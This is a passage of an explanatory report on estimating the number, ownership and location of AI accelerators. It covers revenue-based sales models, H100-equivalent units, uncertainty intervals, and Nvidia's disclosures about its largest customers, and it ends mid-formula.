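# Uncertainty in estimates of where the world's AI accelerators are

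## What has to be counted, and what counts as a location?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built or mainly used to train and run AI models. Both tasks consist largely of huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and an accelerator performs many of them at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from). Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the main open data on the subject. According to its overview, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.

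No public register lists where AI accelerators are or who owns them. Researchers estimate both from sales figures, company accounts, customs records, satellite images and power supply, and their estimates often differ. This is partly because the data are poor and partly because two people counting "China's chips" can be counting different things.

### From designer to data centre

A designer such as Nvidia, which does not manufacture its own chips, sends files describing a chip's physical layout to a factory, known as a foundry or fab. The foundry makes the chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon typically 30 centimetres across (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*). TSMC, which does most of its work in Taiwan, is the foundry for nearly all leading accelerators. It also joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, to form the finished package. Google's TPUs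 involve another company, Broadcom, which handles the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the chips to Google. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

A packaged accelerator is then installed in a server, alongside ordinary processors, cables and power supplies. One common Nvidia system is a rack that holds 72 GPUs. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble or sell most of them. Epoch AI's methodology for its chip sales data cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A distributor may buy the servers and resell them. The owner then takes delivery and places the machines in a data centre, a building with the power, cooling and network connections to run them.

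Each handover leaves a usually private record, and each seller tends to know its customer much better than its customer's customer. For example, Nvidia can record a sale to a server maker in one country while the finished server goes to a buyer in another.

### Owner, location, host and user

An accelerator has an owner, a host that runs the machine it sits in, and a user who runs work on it. These can be three parties in three countries.

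A US cloud company might buy a chip and place it in a data centre in Malaysia, where a local firm runs the machines. It might then rent the chip to a Chinese internet company, whose engineers use it over the network from Beijing. A map of owners would put this chip in the United States, a map of physical locations in Malaysia, and a map of users in China. All three maps would be correct, but adding the US figure from the first to the Malaysian figure from the second would count the chip twice. A map of hosts, the firms that run the machines, would also put the chip in Malaysia, but only because the operator is Malaysian. If a Singaporean firm ran the machines, that map would put the chip in Singapore.

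*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, includes a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that links the US company Oracle with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for chip owners, imports and users. The owners dataset would list the invented chip under the US cloud company, because Epoch AI credits rented computing power to the company that rents it out. "China" in that dataset means chips bought by companies based in mainland China and excludes whatever those companies rent abroad. The imports dataset covers the country where chips arrive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) use it in *The Epoch Brief* to report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has arrived in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five leading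 AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the accelerators they use. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Anthropic was probably the only or main user. Capacity can also be rented more than once. Microsoft rents some from neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) and then rents it to its own customers. Ownership itself can be unclear when a technology company shares a data centre with outside investors through a joint venture. In such cases, Epoch AI assigns ownership informally rather than by strict legal or financial criteria.

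The kind of location that matters depends on how the estimate will be used. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China, and the officials who enforce those export controls need to know both where the chips are and who uses them. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible number, any judgement of how well the controls work is a hunch. Inspectors checking an international agreement on AI, such as one that limited the size of training runs, would want a list of sites and hosts, because a chip missing from the list could be used for work that the agreement forbids. A third group wants to know how many providers would have to cooperate to deny computing power to an AI system running without permission. The host matters most to this group because it can switch the machine off, so even small hosts that barely affect a national total are important.

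### Sold, delivered, installed and running

A chip counts as sold when its vendor books the revenue, which happens when the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer. Epoch AI points out that this customer may be a server assembler. The final owner receives the chip later, and installation can take weeks or months more. In its model of OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts working 1.5 to 6 months after Nvidia sells it, with a middle value of about three months.

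This lag matters because the industry is growing quickly. The computing power it adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the whole stock grows at that pace, a lag of one quarter means about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold is not yet working. With a lag of two quarters, the share is more than a third.

Some chips can sit in warehouses much longer, for lack of electricity or for political reasons. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China, while Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Export licences are even weaker evidence of where chips are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes US records of licences for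 Nvidia and AMD chips, labelled "Approved, not shipped". These records show that the US government gave permission, but they do not confirm that any chips were delivered.

Installed stock, meaning the chips in place and working at a given date, is smaller than total sales because some sold chips have not yet been installed and others have failed or been retired. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is between three and six years. ChinaTalk's count for China does not deduct chips that have burnt out.

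Not all installed chips are in use at any given moment. Estimates of a country's chip count based on how much AI work it does therefore depend heavily on the share assumed to be in use. The demand-side instalment of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a central guess of 20% for China. Changing that guess by one percentage point changes the final estimate by the equivalent of roughly 186,000 Nvidia H100s.

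### Chips of unequal power

That last figure uses the field's standard unit. Accelerators differ so much in power that a plain count can mislead, and researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. The formula for one type of chip is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

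The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit number uses eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. A company's or country's total is the sum across all its chip types. The conversion rates below are based on figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk.

| Accelerator | Designer | H100e per chip (approx.) |
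|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| H100, H200, H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.66 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

A country's estimated share of the world's AI accelerators can depend on whether chips or computing power are counted. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on Epoch AI's import data, gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because China relies more heavily on weaker chip models.

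A serious weakness of H100e is that it counts only arithmetic operations, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls "only half the story". The best example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, by ChinaTalk's figures, equal to only about 224,000 H100e. Yet the H20 has very high memory bandwidth, the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its computing units. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to fetch a large part of the model from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

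ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference (serving models to users). Before the H20 went into mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, under a headline naming the H20, that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. If that advantage held in practice, 1.5 million H20s would do the inference work of about 1.8 million H100s, eight times what their H100e figure suggests. The H100e figure is a fairer guide for training large models.

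The H200 and H800 raise the same problem, because each counts as exactly one H100e despite differing from the H100. IFP, a US think tank, notes that the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but has more and better memory and is better at inference. The H800, an earlier chip that Nvidia made for China, communicates with other chips more slowly than the H100 but has roughly the same arithmetic performance.

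Epoch AI has begun to publish an alternative to H100e. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their raw arithmetic speed. Li applied this index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (serving models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e remains the common unit, largely because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet. But data sheets list theoretical speeds, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how closely Huawei's chips and software match theirs in practice.

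### What the ranges mean

These estimates usually come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Even when an estimator judges these ranges well, the true value will fall outside about one in ten of them.

Most of the intervals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer tries out many combinations of guesses. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is a good example. It starts from OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. To turn power into chips, the modellers need several facts that outsiders do not have:

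- OpenAI may have rounded the figure, by up to 50 megawatts in either direction.
- The figure most likely means IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that it also covers cooling and other building loads, in which case there are fewer chips.
- A longer lag between sale and installation would mean that OpenAI had more of the older chips, which do less computing per watt.

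For each unknown, the modellers write down a spread of plausible values. A computer draws one value at random from each spread, calculates the resulting H100e, then repeats the process. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times in a simulation of chip smuggling. The median is the middle result in order of size, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For OpenAI, the median is 1.74 million H100e and the 90% interval is 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

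A simulation's range reflects only the uncertainties that its makers thought to include. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2025 was 240,000 H100e. After news of an alleged scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro to supply Chinese buyers with $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. For this reason, a second estimate from different evidence is often more reassuring than a narrow range. Epoch AI has a second estimate for OpenAI, based on the company's reported spending on cloud computing. Its median is 1.64 million H100e, close to that of the first.

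The intervals for two companies can overlap even when company A probably owns more Nvidia chips than company B. Epoch AI warns against taking the overlap to mean that B might well be ahead, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. If the true total is higher than expected, both companies probably own more than expected, and A can stay ahead of B.

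## How many AI accelerators have been sold?

Estimates of who owns the world's AI accelerators, or which countries they are in, usually start with an estimate of how many the designers have sold, so any error in the sales estimate carries over. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, but publicly traded ones have to publish their revenue, and Epoch AI's chip sales model mostly uses revenue to estimate how many chips were sold.

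### Nvidia's revenue and prices

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into "networking" and "compute". Compute consists mainly of accelerators and the servers Nvidia sells them in, plus a little software and cloud rental. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes each quarter's compute revenue, splits it between chip models, and divides each model's share by that model's average price.

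For example, Nvidia did not fully break down its revenue by chip for its fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, but its comments to investors provide much of the breakdown. It reported $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell generation (the B200 and related chips) in the final quarter. About 13% of revenue came from China, where Nvidia was selling the H20. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and H200, the main chips of the earlier Hopper generation.

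| Nvidia, February 2024 to January 2025 | US$ billion (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Compute revenue | 102 |
| Software and cloud rental (about 3%) | −3 |
| H20 (about 13%) | −13 |
| Blackwell | −11 |
| Left for the H100 and H200 | 75 |

Epoch AI estimates that the average price of these two chips in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000. At those prices, $75 billion corresponds to about 2.3 to 3.0 million chips. The middle of the price range, about $28,200, gives 2.7 million.

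The real model repeats this for each quarter and draws the prices at random. In Epoch AI's January 2026 results table, the medians for the four quarters of 2024 add up to 2.67 million. For July to September, the median is 791,000, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000.

Price is the weakest input. Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips, and press reports often leave unclear whether a price covers a bare chip or a share of a complete server. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. That September, the Financial Times quoted the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. In one 2023 cost breakdown, an eight-GPU server sells for 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. When Nvidia sells the whole server, much of that difference counts as compute revenue, so Epoch AI assumes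 prices somewhat above those reported for bare chips.

Blackwell prices are even harder to estimate because Nvidia's customers mostly buy these chips in racks of 72. Estimates of the price of one rack range from $2.6 million (the bank HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis), or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price pays for cables and switches, which Nvidia books as networking revenue. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for the first racks, a range it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

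### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Nvidia had begun counting the two silicon dies in each package as separate GPUs, so the Blackwell figure represents 3 million packages.

For the same period, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million against Nvidia's 7 million. But the model's estimate of total computing power is still roughly 7% too low, because one Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e.

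Epoch AI offers several possible reasons for the shortfall in Blackwells:

- The model may assign too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific.
- It uses the price of chips in the large racks. Blackwells sold in other forms cost less, so the same revenue would cover more of them.
- It may overstate the share of the B300, a more expensive upgrade to the B200.
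- Its Blackwell prices may simply be too high.

Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap. The model's 2.54 million Blackwells contain about 5 million pieces of silicon, and the head of a listed company is unlikely to round that up to 6 million. The model's error bars don't cover the gap either, since the 95th percentiles for every type of Blackwell and every quarter add up to only 2.97 million.

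Huang said that the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but the model assigns about $126 billion to them. At $25,000 each, $126 billion would mean 5 million chips, which Huang would probably not have described as 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million. Some of the extra revenue may have come from servers, software or lesser chips that the model does not separate out.

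The close match on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the modellers found in January 2026 that a bug had applied higher prices than they intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The model's Hopper count therefore matches Nvidia's partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model to match. The 15% miss on Blackwell, which Epoch AI left unresolved, is a better guide to the revenue method's accuracy when there is no disclosed figure to correct it against.

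### Google's and AMD's chips

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, and around 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google. As a cross-check, it scales up Google's estimated 2024 spending on TPUs, $7 billion to $7.5 billion, by the growth in Google's total capital spending, which gives $12 billion to $13 billion.

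No company publishes the price of a TPU either. Epoch AI estimates it from a bill of materials, which adds up the cost of the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging and smaller parts such as power components. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI thinks the margin is around 60% but could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin, so the same spending by Google would buy 43% more chips at the lower price. Epoch AI's median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, which matches a report in The Information. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips than Epoch AI's median price.

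The assumed mix of TPU models matters even more for computing power. After feedback from experts in January 2026, Epoch AI decided that Google had switched production to new generations faster than Epoch had thought. That change, along with slightly lower margins, raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only about 5%.

This method has become harder to apply during 2026, because Google is no longer the only large customer for Broadcom's accelerators. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports a forecast of $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for a single quarter, more than Broadcom earned from AI chips in all of fiscal 2025. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were all growing. CRN's *Broadcom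 Q3 Results* adds that Broadcom had started shipping another new Google model, the TPU 8i. Modellers have to guess the share of each new customer and product. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (November 2026) estimated that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second.

Sales of AMD's accelerators, which are named Instinct, are hard to estimate mainly because AMD combines their revenue with that of ordinary server processors. AMD disclosed that Instinct revenue had passed $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters it gives no split. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that accelerators brought in 35% to 50% of AMD's $4.34 billion of data-centre revenue.

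### The Trainium2 estimate

Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house and does not publish revenue figures detailed enough for the same calculation. When Epoch AI first released its data in January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips during 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI noted in its table that it was "relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M".

The estimate relied heavily on two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Madison, Mississippi. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI reckoned that the two sites together had about 1 million Trainium2 chips in operation at the end of 2025. It then had to scale up from two campuses to the whole of Amazon:

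total = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI guessed that the campuses held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. The total is about 2.5 million if both shares are at the low end of their ranges, and under 1.4 million if both are at the high end. Epoch AI later turned this reasoning into a formal model, which gave a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

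On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". In March, Epoch AI cut its own estimate to 1.4 million. Its first estimate had been too high by a factor of 1.8, and it had been relatively confident that the true number was above 2 million.

Amazon's figure is also ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number is probably for early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%, far less than the gap between the two estimates.

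If Amazon's total and the site counts are both right, the two campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips. That is possible only near the top of both ranges Epoch AI guessed. Either Amazon kept very few of these chips for anyone except Anthropic, or the site counts were too high. The interval for New Carlisle alone is 500,000 to 1 million chips, which is wide enough to make the second explanation plausible.

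An earlier forecast by Morgan Stanley was more accurate. In February 2025 the bank predicted that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives a total that matches Amazon's figure. The bank based its forecast on how TSMC was allocating its capacity for advanced packaging, one of the last stages of production. One success doesn't show that packaging data are generally more reliable than site data, but using them avoids having to guess what share of the chips two visible sites contained, which caused the error here.

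The mistake was very large for anyone estimating what Amazon owns, but it had little effect on the world total. Removing 1.1 million Trainium2 chips subtracts about 740,000 H100e, less than 5% of the computing power then on record.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei's Ascend chips and relies on other analysts, whose estimates for 2025 differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 chips, most of them the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

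Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department was counting only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had previously obtained processor silicon from TSMC and memory from abroad, and could still build Ascends from those supplies. If Epoch AI is right, both ends of the range could be correct counts of different sets of chips. Epoch AI settles on 800,000, largely because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the other sources.

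Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, is much narrower than the gap between its estimate and the Commerce Department's figure. Even if all 200,000 chips in the Commerce Department's figure were 910Cs, they would amount to only about 154,000 H100e. In its data table, Epoch AI calls its ranges for Huawei's unit numbers "relatively unprincipled" and tells readers not to take them too literally.

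The uncertainty about Huawei has a large effect on estimates for China but a small one on estimates for the world. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Sales are much easier to estimate for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, because its annual report gives the number of chips sold. It sold 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators. The figures for 2024 are also consistent with each other. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of revenue that year, and according to separate reporting, ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 accelerators sold, or about 80%.

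### Commercial shipment trackers

Several research firms sell their own shipment estimates, and the public sees only scattered figures from them. SemiAnalysis says it told paying clients in August 2025 about large increases in TPU orders, and in September that Anthropic would be a major buyer. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. These firms can therefore have good information early, but outsiders cannot inspect the models behind their estimates. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) is also written for subscribers.

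Some of the best-known public figures measure money rather than chips. The market research firm IDC puts investment in AI infrastructure at $318 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times passage reproduced in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Converting that into a number of accelerators would require knowing how much was spent on them and at what prices. The TrendForce figure used in Epoch AI's work on Cambricon is the share of the company's revenue that came from cloud chips, 99.6% in the first half of 2025. Omdia, by contrast, estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 (Inferentia is an older Amazon line).

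The table compares the public figures from other sources with Epoch AI's current estimates. For the H20, it uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate.

| Chips | Outside estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, 2024 | 1 million (analysts cited by Reuters) | 960,000 |
| Trainium2, 2025 | 1.1 million (Morgan Stanley forecast) | 1.1 million |
| All Trainium and Inferentia, 2024 | 1.3 million (Omdia) | 500,000 to 1.3 million |
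| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | 805,000 (SemiAnalysis); 700,000 (Bernstein); 200,000 (US Commerce Department) | 800,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590, 2024 | 25,000 to 26,000 (analysts including IDC) | 25,000 |

The estimates in this table are less independent than their agreement suggests. Epoch AI took its 910C figure from SemiAnalysis, so their near-identical Huawei totals count as one estimate. Epoch AI also took the top of its range for Amazon's 2024 chips from Omdia, and several of the prices it considered in its Nvidia model from SemiAnalysis.

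Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of accelerator sales in the last quarter of 2025, almost certainly repackages Epoch AI's data. Its figure for Huawei, 132,000 H100e, is exactly the one in Epoch AI's table for that quarter. The chart also gives 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD and 221,000 for Amazon.

Factory capacity provides a partly separate way to estimate sales, as in Morgan Stanley's forecast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset covers the shares of advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. A sales estimate must be wrong if it requires more packaging than TSMC could supply.

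### From chips sold to chips installed

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. In practice, it counts chips at different stages depending on the designer. It counts Nvidia's chips when Nvidia books the sale, so it excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory. The TPU figures reflect what Broadcom has produced, and Amazon's "landed" chips may already have been running.

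By the end of 2025, designers had sold accelerators totaling about 20 million H100e. The figures in Voronoi's chart for the fourth quarter add up to about 4.5 million. If chips take one quarter to go into service, only about 15.5 million H100e were running at the end of the year.

Retirement has had a smaller effect so far. Epoch AI does not deduct chips that have failed or that owners have permanently switched off. The medians in its table add up to about 3.2 million Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023, equal to about 1.6 million H100e. If all of them had gone out of service by the end of 2025, the world would have had about 16% fewer accelerators, but their combined computing power would have been only about 8% lower. Retirement will matter more if growth slows, because older chips will make up more of the total.

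The count also leaves out some accelerator families, including Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI judges that all the families it does not track provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. The count excludes gaming cards too, though some people use them for AI.

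Leaving out one chip can inflate the count of another. Epoch AI's model assumes no sales of Nvidia's L40, a less powerful data-centre GPU, but keeps L40 revenue in the compute total and converts it into H100s. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. If that forecast was right, the model overcounts H100s for that year by roughly 65,000 to 100,000, against a median estimate of 889,000.

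### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first version of the world total in January 2026, at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load. The Nvidia data behind that total ended in October 2025, while the later figure of about 20 million H100e covers sales through the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was coincidentally also about 20 million, because powerful Blackwells offset the many weaker chips. Nvidia made about half of the chips, and its chips supplied about two-thirds of the computing power.

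Published growth rates differ mainly because they cover different periods and measure different things. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, reports a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year for the period starting in 2024, which excludes that surge. Epoch AI estimates that the accumulated stock, which can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales, tripled during 2025.

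Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that it could reflect a lull between product generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

A rough extrapolation puts cumulative sales slightly above 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, designers sold about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li found to the 15.5 million H100e sold by September 2025 gives almost the same total, but both calculations depend on Epoch AI's sales data.

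## Which companies own them?

When a company designs accelerators for its own use, the owner is easy to identify. Epoch AI attributes all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It attributes Huawei's Ascends to Chinese companies as a group. Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to determine because Nvidia has many customers and rarely discloses what any one of them bought. Epoch AI estimates the combined share of Nvidia's sales that went to its largest customers, then divides that share among them.

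### What Nvidia discloses about its largest customers

Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. The share is usually about half, but the group of customers it covers varies. In most quarters the figure has been for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead gave a figure for "hyperscalers", which also include Meta. Meta probably accounts for more than a tenth of the revenue, so if the first group accounts for half, the second accounts for about 60%.

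These percentages are also estimates. Many of the chips reach cloud companies through server makers, so Nvidia works out the final buyer from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

In May 2026 Nvidia began publishing a dollar breakdown of its data-centre revenue by customer type. Its new "Hyperscale" category covers the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies (Nvidia, 2026). In its next quarterly results, Nvidia moved one company into this category, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised earlier quarters to match. The table gives the original and revised figures as shares of data-centre revenue.

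| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Hyperscale, first version | Hyperscale, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, roughly 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers including Meta, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

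Reclassifying one customer raised the January 2026 share by 14 percentage points. The categories are also hard to reconcile. For April 2025, the first version of the Hyperscale figure was smaller than Nvidia's earlier figure for large cloud providers, even though Hyperscale's definition sounds broader.

Nvidia did not name the company it moved, but SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, fits well. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX began renting out its AI data centres in 2026, which would count as a change of business model. Comparing the two versions shows that the unnamed company bought about $3.0 billion of hardware between February and July 2024, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. xAI switched on its first 100,000 that September.

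Epoch AI estimates that xAI owned about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. That is probably much too low if SpaceX is the unnamed company that had spent $24 billion by late January 2026. The spending would come to $44,000 per H100e, whereas Blackwell racks cost less than $20,000 per H100e. Epoch AI bases its estimate mainly on what was running at two campuses near Memphis, and warns that this method usually misses chips xAI has received but not yet switched on.

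Nvidia's first version of the split supports Epoch AI's estimate for the hyperscalers as a group. It puts Hyperscale at 54.5% of data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026. In April, before Nvidia published any split, Epoch AI estimated just over 55% for the five companies. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's estimate drew on Nvidia's earlier statements.

### Dividing the total among five companies

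To divide the hyperscalers' purchases among them, Epoch AI starts from two analyst estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, most recently in January 2025. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
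|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | none | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Nvidia's total revenue includes gaming cards and other products that hyperscalers are unlikely to buy in quantity. Data-centre products made up about 88% of it in 2024, so a hyperscaler's share of data-centre revenue is somewhat higher than its share of the total. Epoch AI rescales Omdia's counts so that the five companies add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which means Omdia's figures affect only the proportions between the companies.

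The analysts agree that Microsoft bought about twice as much as any other company and that Meta came second. They are less sure about Amazon and Google. In August 2024 Bloomberg estimated that Google was slightly ahead of Amazon, but five months later it put Amazon ahead.

Meta is one of the few companies whose own figure can be compared with an analyst's estimate. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate. Meta never confirmed that it met the plan, and Omdia may have counted only part of the year, so the gap does not show which figure is wrong.

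Epoch AI found no equally recent analyst shares for 2025, so it adjusts the 2024 shares until they agree with Nvidia's quarterly statements. Press reports help set a minimum. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. Some buyers cancelled or delayed orders because the racks overheated, but all four presumably bought other Nvidia chips too. Nvidia has since given firmer information about Amazon's future purchases, announcing on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs by mid-2028.

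A share of revenue still has to become a number of chips, and large customers get more chips for their money. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than some neoclouds do. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount, the adjustment is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

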